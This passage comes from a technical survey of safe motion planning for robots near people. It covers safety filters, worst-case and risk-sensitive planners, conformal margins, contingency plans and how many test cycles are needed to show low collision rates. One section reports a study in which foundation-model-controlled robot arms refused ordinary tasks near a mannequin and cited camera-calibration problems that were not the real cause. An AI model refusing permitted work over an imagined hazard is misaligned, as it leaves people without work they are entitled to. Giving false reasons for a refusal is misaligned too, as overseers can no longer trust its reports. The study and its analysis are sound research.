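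### Safety filters

A *safety filter* lets an ordinary planner run the robot and overrides the planner only when necessary. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a filter as a monitor that checks each proposed command and an intervention that replaces unsafe ones. A reachability-based filter accepts any command while the robot is well inside the safe set and switches to a backup controller at the boundary. A *control barrier function* intervenes more gradually by limiting how quickly the robot may approach the boundary.

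A filter needs recent measurements and a backup action that will work. In the example with the guard, if the camera image is one step old, the hand may already be 20 cm closer than it appears, so the arm needs that much more room. Separation rules for industrial robots, covered in a later section, use similar arithmetic.

A filter can also make a robot inefficient. Hu (2025) points out in *From Gambits to Assurances* that a planner that ignores the filter may keep triggering it. At the bench, a filter that guarded against any possible movement of the worker's hand would probably interrupt the fast plan on most cycles, because a hand heading left can turn right while the arm is crossing. Interruptions can also spoil the work, for example by leaving an uneven surface on something a person and a robot are making together. Hu proposes a planner that predicts the filter's interventions and changes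 course early enough to avoid them.

### A faster search for the worst response

Christie and Losey's method, *Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (MCLQ), finds an approximate solution that a robot can calculate as it moves. It first simplifies the game by treating the next state, close to the current path, as a linear function of the present state and the two players' actions, and the cost as a quadratic function. This simpler game has equal upper and lower values, and standard equations give each player's best response to the other. MCLQ alternates between the worst human response to the robot's strategy and the robot's best reply until both stop changing, then uses the result only as a first guess.

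MCLQ then improves the guess by random search, using the original movements and costs. An inner loop holds the robot's plan fixed and makes small random changes to the person's actions, keeping any that raise the cost. It also keeps a change that lowers the cost by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-k\Delta}$, where $k$ is a setting below 20. If $k=10$, it keeps a change that lowers the cost by 0.1 about 37 percent of the time, and one that lowers it by 1 almost never. This lets the search move on from a response that is bad for the robot but not the worst. An outer loop then makes a random change to the robot's plan and keeps the change if it lowers the cost against the response just found, again with occasional exceptions. The robot repeats the search at every step of the interaction.

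According to Christie and Losey's analysis, the search approaches the best worst-case plan as the number of tries grows, but a moving robot has to stop after a fixed number. The outer loop tests each new plan against the response found for the previous one. If it changes the plan in the final round, the robot carries out the new plan before the inner loop has searched for the worst response to it.

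To prevent excessive caution, MCLQ lets the designer limit how far the imagined person departs from a predicted sequence of actions $\hat w$:

$$\lVert \hat w-w\rVert^2\le\lambda.$$

The *safety margin* $\lambda$ limits how far the imagined person can depart from the prediction over the whole sequence. With $\lambda=1$, the person could depart by one unit in a single step, or by 0.2 units in each of 25 steps. With $\lambda=0$, the robot plans as if its prediction were exact.

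### What the simulations and the drone study measured

Christie and Losey tested MCLQ in three simulated environments, each with one robot and one simulated person:

- In the point-mass environment, both moved across a flat plane, with linear movement and a quadratic cost.
- In the driving environment, both followed a more realistic model of steering, and the cost rose steeply as they came close.
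- In the manipulator environment, two seven-jointed arms picked up and placed objects in a shared space. One arm stood in for the person, and the state had 26 numbers.

The researchers compared MCLQ with two methods that rely on linear-quadratic approximations and, where possible, with an exact solution. All the methods had similar costs in the point-mass environment, as expected, because the approximation is exact there. In the other two environments, MCLQ had lower costs than the approximate methods. It also needed the least computing time in all three. The exact solution took more than an hour to compute for driving, and the researchers couldn't compute it for the arms.

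The main figure for these tests shows the average cost over 100 simulations, with standard deviations. The simulated people pursued their own goals with some randomness and did not try to cause collisions. The results therefore show that a worst-case planner can do well on average around fairly ordinary people, but not how high the cost could go, which the method is designed to limit.

In another simulation, which is more informative about safety, a robot crossed a plane among one to ten people. It expected each person to walk straight to a goal, but they often strayed. As the researchers increased $\lambda$, the robot had fewer collisions but took longer paths. They also varied whether the robot expected a person to ignore it, avoid it or follow it. Collisions were generally rarest when this expectation matched the person's behaviour. A robot that expected to be followed kept further away,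 and sometimes failed to reach its goal as a result. So a robot that plans for the worst within a margin still needs a good prediction of what people will do.

In the drone study, 24 people each built a Lego tower at a central station, fetching blocks from three other stations while a small drone circled the room. Each person spent five minutes with MCLQ and five with ILQ, one of the approximate methods. Christie and Losey counted the drone's completed circuits and its collisions, which they defined as coming within half a metre of the person. Participants also rated how safe they felt and how attentive and predictable the drone seemed.

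MCLQ had significantly fewer collisions than ILQ, and participants rated it as safer and more attentive. It also completed more circuits and seemed more predictable, but neither difference was statistically significant. These results are good evidence that the better search helped, but they don't show that worst-case planning is better than minimising expected cost, because ILQ also plans against an adversary. The collision count includes every approach within half a metre, so it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a blow to the head.

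### Robots that freeze

So far, the cautious plan has cost 15 whatever the worker does, because the worker only reaches for a bin. Suppose the worker might also lean over the back of the bench, where the cautious plan carries the part, and a collision there also costs 100. In a third option, the *retreat plan*, the arm withdraws and waits for the worker to step away, which always costs 40. The worst cases of the fast and cautious plans are now both 100, so a minimax planner chooses to retreat. If workers lean over the back once in 10,000 cycles, retreating adds about 250,000 in delay over those cycles, compared with the cautious plan, and avoids one collision that would have added 85.

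In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) named an extreme form of this the *freezing robot problem*. Once a crowd becomes complicated enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. This can happen when cautious predictions of where each person might go cover every route through the crowd. In an example from *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajcsy, 2022), a robot planning against the worst-case prediction has to leave the environment entirely to avoid a single person.

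Trautman and Krause argue that uncertainty contributes little to the freezing problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot without a model of cooperation could freeze even if it knew everyone's path exactly. In a dense crowd, there may be no gap wide enough for the robot until somebody steps aside, as people do for each other. Planning as if in a zero-sum game rules this out, because the robot assumes that people never help it. A worker who sees the arm coming will usually pull back, but a robot that counts on this needs another way to protect a worker who hasn't noticed it.

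Hu (2025) asks whether it is enough for a self-driving car to avoid a fallen cyclist 99.9 percent of the time if it can do so only by always stopping and waiting for the cyclist to move. The car would get an excellent score on a test that counts only collisions.

### Declining to work near a mannequin

Robots that don't use minimax planning can also become too cautious. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested robot arms controlled by *foundation models*, large general-purpose AI models that interpret camera images and choose the arm's movements. The tasks included moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife.

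On a physical robot, four of the five models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) declined both tasks without moving the arm. The fifth, Grok 4.7, attempted both, and the researchers classed both runs as harmful, a label that includes dangerous movements without contact. In 36 similar simulated runs per model, GPT-6 Astra had completed 30 safely and had three harmful runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol had completed 25 safely and had nine harmful runs. Gemini 4 Argon had completed only eight. Zhu and colleagues call the greater caution on the physical robot the *Human-Presence Gap*. The gap remained when a safety layer was added to check each task and action. With that layer, the arm lifted in a few runs, but no run finished either task.

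When the researchers asked why, the models' answers cited camera accuracy and calibration errors. The "person" was a mannequin. When the researchers replaced its arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started at once, though the cameras and calibration had not changed. Zhu and colleagues suspect the cause was built-in safety rules that apply when a person is present.

Each model attempted each task only once in the main physical test, so the exact count means little. Refusing to move a cleaver around someone's hand may also be sensible. The comparison with the phone and power strip is stronger evidence that the presence of something resembling a person changed the models' behaviour. None of these models was solving a zero-sum game, so the study provides little evidence about minimax planners. Its practical lesson is that a robot can have a low rate of harm because it refuses tasks.

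### Using the worst case only near a collision

Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, propose assuming the worst case only at *critical states*, where the next action could cause a collision. Their planner looks up to four seconds ahead. Before extending a path, it checks whether a pedestrian could cause a collision by changing velocity within a set limit, and abandons the path if so. To estimate delays, it uses an ordinary prediction of pedestrians' movements instead of assuming they will be as obstructive as possible.

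One study simulated 20 crossings in which a robot met three pedestrians, some of them more aggressive or more cautious than the planner predicted. The study's planner had a mean delay of 3.22 seconds, compared with 4.95 seconds for one that assumed the worst throughout. A third planner, which used the ordinary prediction and checked for collisions only just before moving, had a mean delay of 3.35 seconds. None of the three had a collision, but a planner that used the ordinary prediction without any collision check would have collided in 70 percent of trials.

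The worst-case check was therefore mainly responsible for preventing collisions, and assuming the worst everywhere else mainly added delay. The evidence on safety is limited, since 20 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate above 10 percent. The trials also didn't count contact at or below 0.3 metres per second as a collision. Lo and colleagues chose that threshold because people easily avoid slow objects, a reason that is more convincing in a corridor than at a bench where a robot arm could trap a hand.

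### Removing actions the person is unlikely to take

A robot can also be less cautious if it shrinks the adversary's choices as it learns about the person. In a simulated roundabout in Bajcsy's thesis, a robot that guards against everything another driver could do abandons its merge even though the driver is making room. A second version infers how the driver responds to the robot and removes some states from the unsafe set. If the driver stops behaving as the model predicts, the robot restores the full set.

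Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, include the learning itself in the reachability calculation. Their state contains the robot's belief $b$ as well as everyone's positions. Each type of person $\theta$, such as a pedestrian or a Segway rider, has its own set of possible actions $\mathcal U_\theta$. The adversary may choose only from the types that the robot still considers likely enough:

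$$\widehat{\mathcal U}(x,b)=\bigcup_{\theta:\,b(\theta)\ge\epsilon}\mathcal U_\theta(x).$$

The designer sets the threshold $\epsilon$. The robot stops considering a type when its probability falls below $\epsilon$, but considers it again if the probability rises back above. The calculation accounts for these future changes, so the robot can proceed if it will learn of a danger early enough to respond. The robot can also move so as to make the person reveal their type, while the adversary can behave ambiguously to keep the robot uncertain.

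The guarantee depends on the *inference hypothesis* that the person never takes an action that belongs only to types whose probability is below the threshold. At the bench, a reading that points to bin A leaves bin B with a probability of about 0.6 percent. With a threshold of 1 percent, the robot would rule out bin B and use the fast plan, so a misleading start could still end in a collision. It would keep bin B and use the cautious plan if the threshold were 0.5 percent. The threshold works much like the probabilistic limits in the next section, and it is only as reliable as the belief.

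Hu and colleagues first tested the method on a road-crossing problem small enough to solve on a grid. They set the threshold at 20 percent, ran 1,000 trials with each planner, and counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure. They then repeated the trials with people who violated the hypothesis by acting like types whose probability was as low as 5 percent.

| Planner guards against | Failures, hypothesis holds | Mean time, hypothesis holds | Failures, hypothesis broken |
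| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable type only | 11 percent | 4.49 s | 16.4 percent |
| Types above the threshold, ignoring future learning | 3.1 percent | 5.20 s | 3.7 percent |
| Every type, always | 0 percent | 6.27 s | 0 percent |
| Types above the threshold, including future learning | 0 percent | 4.73 s | 3.3 percent |

When the hypothesis held, planning that included future learning stayed safe and recovered most of the lost time. When the hypothesis was wrong, only the planner that always guarded against every type had no failures.

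The differences were larger in a version with 18 numbers in the state, where the researchers had to approximate the solution with neural networks. Against a deceptive adversary that respected the hypothesis, the belief-based planner failed in 5.7 percent of trials. The fully cautious planner, which guarded against every type, failed in 22.3 percent and either failed or ran out of time in 84.6 percent. Its failure rate shows how much of the theoretical safety guarantee an approximation can lose. When the adversary could break the hypothesis, the belief-based planner failed in 36.4 percent of trials and the fully cautious one in 8.1 percent.

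When the simulated person walked to a goal somewhat imprecisely, the belief-based planner failed in 0.5 percent of trials and the fully cautious one in 5.2 percent. Of these tests, this is probably the closest to how an ordinary worker behaves, though it leaves out the unexpected behaviour that worst-case planning is meant to cover. *Safety with Agency* (2025) criticises methods that adjust a filter to the robot's uncertainty for often having higher failure rates, and the 36.4 percent result shows how that can happen.

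In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu reports that such a filter failed in 438 of 20,000 simulated crossings against an adversary. The robot's inference was wrong in only 475 crossings, but 338 of those ended in failure. When the inference was right, the filter failed about 0.5 percent of the time.

Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting state whether the inference would go wrong. If it predicts an error, the robot hands control to a person or switches to a more conservative filter. The classifier excluded about 5 percent of starting states. In 20,000 new crossings from the remaining states, the filter failed 107 times, and 101 of those failures still involved wrong inference. From these counts, Hu certifies with very high confidence that the filter is safe in at least 99.21 percent of crossings from such states, compared with 97.34 percent without the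 classifier. The certificate applies to one simulated adversary and randomly chosen starting states. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures, but the certificate does not guarantee safety against everything a person could do.

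## Planning that limits rare large losses without assuming the worst

After a reading that points to bin A, the robot at the bench assigns a 0.6 percent probability to the worker wanting bin B. A robot that minimises expected cost takes the fast plan despite that chance, while a minimax robot ignores how small the chance is. Between these extremes, a planner can give rare losses extra weight, limit how often they happen, keep a safe fallback available, or get the person to reveal their objective sooner.

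### Scoring a plan by its worst futures

A planner that uses CVaR, the average loss in the worst X% of outcomes, has to estimate it while the robot is moving. Han and Zhu (2026) do this in *RCSP* for a wheeled robot among moving obstacles. The robot has a short list of ways an obstacle might move, such as standing still, keeping its speed, giving way or moving aggressively. It updates the probability of each based on what the obstacles have just done, and keeps every probability above a small minimum so that it never rules out any motion on the list.

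The robot then samples $N$ possible futures and simulates every available velocity command $u$ in each of them. In future $i$, the command makes some progress $R_i(u)$ towards the goal and has a risk score $G_i(u)$, which is higher the closer the robot comes to an obstacle. The command's overall score is

$$J(u)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R_i(u)-\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(G_1(u),\dots,G_N(u)\big),$$

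where $\lambda$ sets how much risk counts against progress. The robot picks the command with the highest score, and a safety filter checks it before the robot moves.

The formula averages progress over all the sampled futures but averages risk over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them. Han and Zhu prefer this to using only the worst sample, because a single outlier could then make the robot brake or take a long detour.

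A robot that estimates CVaR from sampled futures can also fail to sample the dangerous ones. After an A reading at the bench, 100 sampled futures would include no reach for bin B about 56 percent of the time, and the robot would then estimate the fast plan's CVaR as 10. With 1,000 samples this would happen only about 0.3 percent of the time, but the robot would need longer to choose a plan.

Han and Zhu tested the method only in simulation. In 30 runs through each of two bottlenecks, the robot always reached its goal without a collision. A version that used mean risk instead of CVaR had one collision in the 60 runs, so this test provides almost no evidence that CVaR was better than the mean. The safety filter mattered much more. Without it, the CVaR planner collided in 47 percent of runs and reached the goal in only 18 percent.

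On a public benchmark with moving obstacles, the new method succeeded in 80 percent of runs, while two established planners that don't use CVaR succeeded in 97 and 93 percent. In the bottleneck tests, the new method needed about half a second to choose each command. A hand moving 20 cm every tenth of a second, as in the previous section, would travel more than a metre in that time.

### Exponential cost

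CVaR requires a designer to decide where the tail begins. *Exponential cost* instead gives steadily more weight to outcomes as they get worse. For a plan with uncertain cost $Z$, it is

$$\rho_\gamma(Z)=\frac1\gamma\ln \mathbb E\big[e^{\gamma Z}\big].$$

The exponential gives large costs extra weight in the average, and the logarithm converts the result back to the original units. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control for Interaction-Aware Planning* (Wang, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2025) shows that this measure is close to the mean cost when $\gamma$ is near zero and approaches the highest possible cost as $\gamma$ becomes very large. For small $\gamma$, it is roughly the mean plus $\gamma/2$ times the variance.

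Without a reading, the fast plan at the bench has an exponential cost of 14.7 for $\gamma=0.001$, 17.0 for $\gamma=0.01$ and 70.1 for $\gamma=0.1$. The cautious plan's exponential cost is 15 for every $\gamma$, so the robot switches to it once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.0024.

The right value of $\gamma$ depends on the units of cost. At $\gamma=0.002$ the fast plan has an exponential cost of 14.9, so the robot chooses it. If the designer doubled every cost and left $\gamma$ unchanged, the fast plan would have an exponential cost of 30.7 and the cautious plan 30, so the robot would switch to the cautious plan even though nothing about the bench had changed. CVaR doesn't have this problem, because doubling every cost doubles the CVaR of every plan and leaves their ranking the same.

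Wang and colleagues simulated a robot and a person approaching each other in a corridor. The person might keep to the middle or move to either side, with probabilities that depended on the robot's position, so the planner had to account for how the robot's movements would change those probabilities. At first, raising $\gamma$ made the robot keep further away and fall further behind its target speed. At the highest values, it kept closer to its target speed again, which the researchers attribute to the planner's limited time horizon. A designer therefore can't assume that a higher $\gamma$ always makes the robot more cautious.

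The calculation is also slow, because the number of possible sequences of human behaviour grows exponentially with the number of steps at which the person might change course. Planning 20 steps (two seconds) ahead took 60 seconds on average, compared with 285 seconds for a standard solver minimising the expected cost. With a simplified problem, planning took 0.09 seconds on average and at most 0.24, for a robot that acts every 0.1 seconds. But that test used an optimistic version of the formula that gives extra weight to good outcomes, which amounts to assuming that the person will tend to cooperate.

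### Risk at each step and over a whole task

Most tasks take many steps, and a planner can apply CVaR at each step or to the total cost. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, apply it at each step, to the states the robot might currently be in. Leaving out the discounting of later costs, the value of a plan from belief $b$ is

$$V(b)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[c(x,a)\big]+\mathbb E\big[V(b')\big].$$

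Here $x$ is the uncertain current state, $c(x,a)$ is the immediate cost of the robot's action $a$, and $b'$ is the next belief. The first term averages the immediate cost over the worst share of current states, but the second is an ordinary average over what might happen next. An existing planner needs only a different cost calculation to use this method. Applying CVaR to the total cost is much harder, because the planner must track the whole distribution of totals.

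Pariente and Indelman warn that the per-step version may underestimate the risk of a whole trajectory when costs are strongly correlated over time. Suppose a job at the bench has ten steps. One worker in 20 is in a hurry, and each step costs 10 with a hurried worker and 1 with anyone else. The robot can tell which kind of worker it has before the first step, so it is certain of the current state at every step. The CVaR at each step is therefore that step's cost, and the average total is 14.5. But the worst 5 percent of jobs cost 100 each, because all the high-cost steps fall in the same jobs.

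If workers instead became hurried at random, independently at each step, and the robot recognised this every time, the per-step measure would still be 14.5, but the average loss in the worst 5 percent of jobs would be only about 30. The per-step measure therefore can't be used to tell these two situations apart, although a hurried worker seems more likely to stay hurried than to change at random.

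This problem didn't show up in Pariente and Indelman's tests, where their planners also achieved the lowest CVaR of the total cost across four simulated tasks. In one task, every step in a dangerous area had a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 90. The average is zero, so an ordinary planner didn't avoid the area and spent about four steps per run there. The per-step CVaR version of the same planner spent 0.04 steps per run there.

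In another task, the robot had to push an object past an obstacle. Collisions fell from 2.79 to 1.66 per run, but the robot finished the task in only 33 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for the ordinary planner. The object's route passed close to the obstacle, so the robot often made a detour or gave up. Weighting the tail can therefore cause a milder form of the freezing problem.

### Setting a safety margin from past errors

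All these calculations depend on the robot's predictions of what people will do. *Conformal risk control* uses past prediction errors to choose a safety margin, without assuming the errors follow a particular distribution. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) uses it to adjust a safety filter.

Their filter gives each robot action a safety score, which is negative if the robot would approach an unsafe state too quickly. The true score $S$ depends on what the people do next, so the robot can calculate only a predicted score $\hat S$. The researchers simulate many interactions and record both. For a margin $\lambda$, the loss is the part of the error that the margin fails to cover:

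$$\ell(\lambda)=\max\{0,\ |S-\hat S|-\lambda\}.$$

In the simplest version of the method, the designer picks the smallest margin for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(\lambda)+B\Big)\le\alpha.$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded errors and $B$ is the largest possible loss. Adding $B$ allows for the possibility that the next interaction results in that loss. Gonzales and colleagues also give more weight to recent time steps, because successive moments of an interaction are not independent.

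This limits the average uncovered error to $\alpha$, but the designer wants to limit the chance of an unsafe action. Because the uncovered error is never negative, the chance that it exceeds $\alpha/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. Adding $\alpha/\delta$ to the margin therefore limits the chance of an unsafe action to $\delta$. With $\alpha=0.01$, the extra margin is 0.2 for a 5 percent limit and 1 for a 1 percent limit, in the units of the safety score.

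The resulting guarantee is that a robot in a safe state will still be safe one time step later with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. It requires that prediction errors have an upper bound and that new interactions resemble the recorded ones. A correction term allows for differences between the two, but it is hard to calculate in practice. The guarantee also covers only one step at a time, and the simulated encounter with one person lasted 80 steps of a tenth of a second. If each step were independently safe with a probability of 99 percent, the robot would stay safe through all 80 only 45 percent of the time.

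Gonzales and colleagues then trained a neural network to choose a margin for each situation, so the robot could be less cautious around people whose movements were easy to predict. They tested it in 500 simulated trips through crowds, using a pedestrian model trained on recordings of real people.

| Safety filter | Collisions | Goal reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores uncertainty about people | 38.8 percent | 96.4 percent |
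| Fixed margin | 10.2 percent | 31.6 percent |
| Margin adapted to the situation | 3.0 percent | 84.8 percent |

The adaptive margin gave by far the best compromise, but it didn't reach the intended 99 percent safety. Gonzales and colleagues say that the network's imperfect margins can't fully guarantee safety in practice. They also expect the method to do worse when people behave differently from those in the data, which could easily happen because the recordings contained no robots and people may walk differently near one.

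A guarantee averaged over all situations can also hold when the failure rate in a rare situation is high. At the bench, the robot that takes the fast plan after an A reading collides in 0.5 percent of all cycles, which meets a 1 percent limit. But it collides in 10 percent of the cycles in which the worker wants bin B. The designer could set a separate margin for each bin, but the formula needs enough data on each. If the largest possible loss is 1 and the limit is 0.01, it needs at least 99 recorded reaches for B, which would take about 2,000 cycles to collect.

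### Keeping a way out

A robot can also choose a first movement that leaves it a good option for every objective. In the contingency games of Peters and colleagues, mentioned at the start, the plan has a shared beginning and then a separate branch for each objective. Let $u_{\theta,t}$ be the robot's action at time $t$ on the branch for objective $\theta$, and $J_\theta$ the cost of that branch. The planner solves

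$$\min_u \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,J_\theta(u_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_{\theta,t}=u_{\theta',t}\ \text{ for all } t<t_b.$$

The *branching time* $t_b$ is when the robot expects to know the objective. Until then, its actions must be the same on every branch. The plan after $t_b$ is based on the assumption that the objective is known for certain, as the formulation in *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) makes explicit. The robot replans after every action.

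If the branching time is too early, the robot relies on information it won't have yet and may commit to a dangerous route. If it is too late, the robot has to follow a compromise for longer than necessary. Using a single branching time also means assuming that the robot will learn everybody's objectives at the same moment. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) allows a different branching time for each person or vehicle. In 100 simulated interactions, this raised the success rate from 66 to 94 percent.

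At the bench, the retreat plan in the previous section withdrew the arm at the start and always cost 40. The arm could instead start along the fast route, slowly enough to stop, and retreat only if the worker's hand turns towards B. This version costs 11 if the worker wants A and 30 if the worker wants B. The robot uses it instead of the fast plan after a reading of A, and still uses the cautious plan after a reading of B.

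| Rule | Mean cost | Average of the worst 5 percent | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast after an A reading, otherwise cautious | 11.15 | 23.5 | 100 |
| Retreat plan after an A reading, otherwise cautious | 11.66 | 16.5 | 30 |
| Always cautious | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The retreat plan adds about half a point per cycle, but it removes the collisions and keeps most of the time saved by inference. A robot that minimises expected cost would still choose the fast plan after an A reading unless the collision penalty was above 201.

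The retreat plan is also useful when the robot's model is wrong. Suppose the robot misreads half of the reaches for B, as in the earlier example with the fixture. The mean cost is then 12.85 under the rule that uses the fast plan and 11.96 under the rule that uses the retreat plan. After an A reading, the retreat plan has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of B is above 1.4 percent. The true probability is 2.8 percent, but the robot estimates 0.6 percent, so it would wrongly choose the fast plan. A designer who distrusts that estimate has a reason to require the retreat plan even if only the mean matters to them.

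Minimising CVaR, here the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes, favours different plans before and after the robot takes its reading. A planner that chose its rule before the reading would always be cautious, because that gives a CVaR of 15 rather than 16.5. But after an A reading, CVaR is 13.2 for the retreat plan and 15 for the cautious one, so the planner would switch to the retreat plan. The designer has to decide whether the limit applies to all cycles together or to each cycle once the robot has its reading.

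The maximum of 30 also depends on the arm always retreating in time. If it were too slow in one retreat out of ten, it would hit the worker in 0.05 percent of cycles, a tenth of the fast plan's collision rate, but the maximum would be 100 again. The same could happen if the worker's hand turned later than the planner expected, since the plan assumes the objective is clear by the branching time.

### Prompting people to show what they want

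Instead of waiting for the objective to become clear, a robot can act in a way that makes the person's next move more informative. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for *critical decision points*, where people with different goals would do different things next. For each state $s$, they add up the differences between the predicted actions for every pair of goals:

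$$M(s)=\sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_j(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Here $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each next action for someone with goal $i$, and $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A state is a critical decision point if $M(s)$ is above a chosen threshold.

In one cooking example, a robot can't tell whether its partner is making oatmeal or a parfait. It fetches a spoon, which is useful for both, and leaves the person to fetch either salt or sugar. The planner looks four actions ahead and balances what it might learn against the risk of a useless action if its guess is wrong.

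The researchers simulated 30 recipes, which took an average of 18.7 steps without mistakes. Their robot added 0.70 steps on average, whereas a robot that put more emphasis on gaining information added 7.02. The second robot often took overly specific actions that didn't help with the recipe. One of the researchers also played the cook in two demonstrations with a physical robot. The new method added one and three steps, while the alternatives added seven to ten.

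Like the earlier method for recognising a change of recipe, this one needs a complete list of goals and a person who takes turns with the robot. It also assumes that the person doesn't change goals.

### Whether probing adds risk

A robot can also learn about someone by moving towards them and seeing how they respond, which, unlike fetching a spoon, can put them in danger. In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) study this kind of *probing* with simulated cars. In one example, a car edges forward at a junction, infers from the other driver's response that they are probably aggressive, and adjusts its crossing.

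Their planner measures how well it knows the other driver by a number called *clarity*,

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+v},$$

where $v$ is the variance of its estimate of the driver's aggressiveness. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann model.) The planner adds a penalty proportional to $1-\beta$ to the cost of each plan, which gives it a reason to seek information. As clarity approaches 1, the penalty disappears and the car stops probing without needing a separate rule. The car also has to keep the CVaR of its safety margin above a minimum that increases with $v$, so it keeps a larger distance from a driver it doesn't understand.

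Wang and colleagues prove that probing can raise the planned cost by at most the weight on the penalty times $1-\beta$, plus any error in solving the problem. This bound limits cost, not collisions. The safety requirement is soft, so the planner can violate it at an added cost, which the bound includes along with the cost of delays. Probing may therefore use up some of the safety margin. The researchers tested this by removing parts of the planner, using a total of 2,880 simulated runs.

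| Planner | Collisions | Success | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treats its best estimate as certain | 5.6 percent | 78.4 percent | 5.01 s |
| Fixed CVaR margin, no probing | 0.5 percent | 86.7 percent | 7.92 s |
| Probing without the adaptive margin | 2.1 percent | 88.2 percent | 6.21 s |
| Probing with the adaptive margin | 0.9 percent | 92.9 percent | 5.63 s |

The planner that didn't probe had the fewest collisions, but it was also the slowest and succeeded less often than the two that probed. This suggests that probing adds risk and that a larger margin under uncertainty removes much of it. However, the planners with and without probing also used different margins, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of probing from the effect of the margin.

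In the bench example, whether probing is worth a risk depends on the reading. Suppose a small test movement would reveal the worker's bin for certain. After a B reading, it would lower the expected cost by about 3.4, because the robot could often use the fast plan instead of the cautious one. After an A reading, it would lower the expected cost by only about 0.5, and even a half-percent chance of hitting the worker's arm would cancel that benefit. Briefly waiting for another reading would be safer but would still take time.

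A robot that probes only when uncertain won't discover that it is confidently wrong. Wang and colleagues' bound on total performance loss assumes that the variance correctly describes the estimate's accuracy. If the variance is too small, the car both stops probing too early and reduces its safety margin. The researchers also assume that the driver's aggressiveness stays the same throughout the interaction.

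### Arranging the workspace

Robots can also recognise people's objectives more easily if the things people reach for are further apart. In *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Tung, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rearrange objects on a table for someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick. The robot tries to infer which object the person wants so that it can help. If two objects are in nearly the same direction, a slightly unsteady movement can make the robot choose the wrong one.

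For each true goal and each alternative, the researchers calculate how much better the true goal explains the expected movement. Let $m$ be this advantage, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two goals' probabilities, and let $v$ now be its variance due to unsteady steering. The *slack* is

$$s=m-z\sqrt v.$$

The factor $z$ depends on the error rate the designer accepts and on the number of objects. For a 5 percent error rate, $z$ is about 1.64 with two objects and 2.45 with eight, because there are more ways to be wrong. The program searches for the layout that maximizes the smallest slack over all pairs of goals. This is a worst-case criterion, but it governs how objects are placed before work starts, so it doesn't make the robot hesitate while someone is using it.

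If every slack is positive, the robot identifies the right goal with at least 95 percent probability, whichever object the person wants. This guarantee assumes that the person has a fixed goal on the robot's list and steers fairly directly towards it, with random errors that follow a bell curve.

In five of six simulated scenes, which had two to five objects each, the robot identified the goal correctly every time in the optimised layout and 88 to 100 percent of the time in random layouts. In the sixth scene, which had eight objects, the best layout raised accuracy from 25 to only 54 percent. Its smallest slack was negative, so the designer would have known beforehand that the guarantee didn't apply. In one of the three-object scenes, the robot took longer to become confident about the goal in the optimised layout (9.4 seconds) than in random layouts (6.9 seconds on average). Tung and colleagues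 simulated the users' steering, so these results don't show how real people would move.

At the bench, the equivalent change would be to move the fixture that makes workers start left on the way to bin B. If this brought the robot's accuracy for those reaches back up from 50 to 90 percent, collisions under the original fast plan would fall from 2.5 to 0.5 percent of cycles. The robot wouldn't have to slow down or test the worker's reactions.

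## Testing for rare large losses

An engineer who has moved the fixture at the bench will want to check that collisions have really fallen from 2.5 to 0.5 percent of cycles. If each cycle ends in a collision with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cycles is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p=0.005$ and $n=100$ this is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61 percent. A test of 100 cycles would therefore probably show no collisions, and the engineer might conclude that the robot never hits anyone. Even with the fixture still in place, the chance of a test with no collisions would be 8 percent.

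To show that the rate is below 0.5 percent, the test has to be long enough that a robot with a rate of 0.5 percent would probably fail it. For 95 percent confidence, the engineer needs $0.995^n\le0.05$, which gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.995}\approx 598.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so the required number of clean cycles is about $3/p$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Showing that the rate is below 0.05 percent takes about 6,000 clean cycles.

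This test is also hard to pass. A robot that hits someone in 0.25 percent of cycles, half the limit, would complete 598 cycles without a collision only 22 percent of the time. A test that allowed one collision would need about 950 cycles.

The engineer can save a lot of time by choosing which cycles to run. At the bench, collisions happen only in reaches for bin B, so an overall collision rate of 0.5 percent means a rate of 10 percent in those reaches. Since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05, 29 reaches for B without a collision are as informative as 598 ordinary cycles without one. But the engineer has to know how common reaches for B are and be right that reaches for A are harmless.

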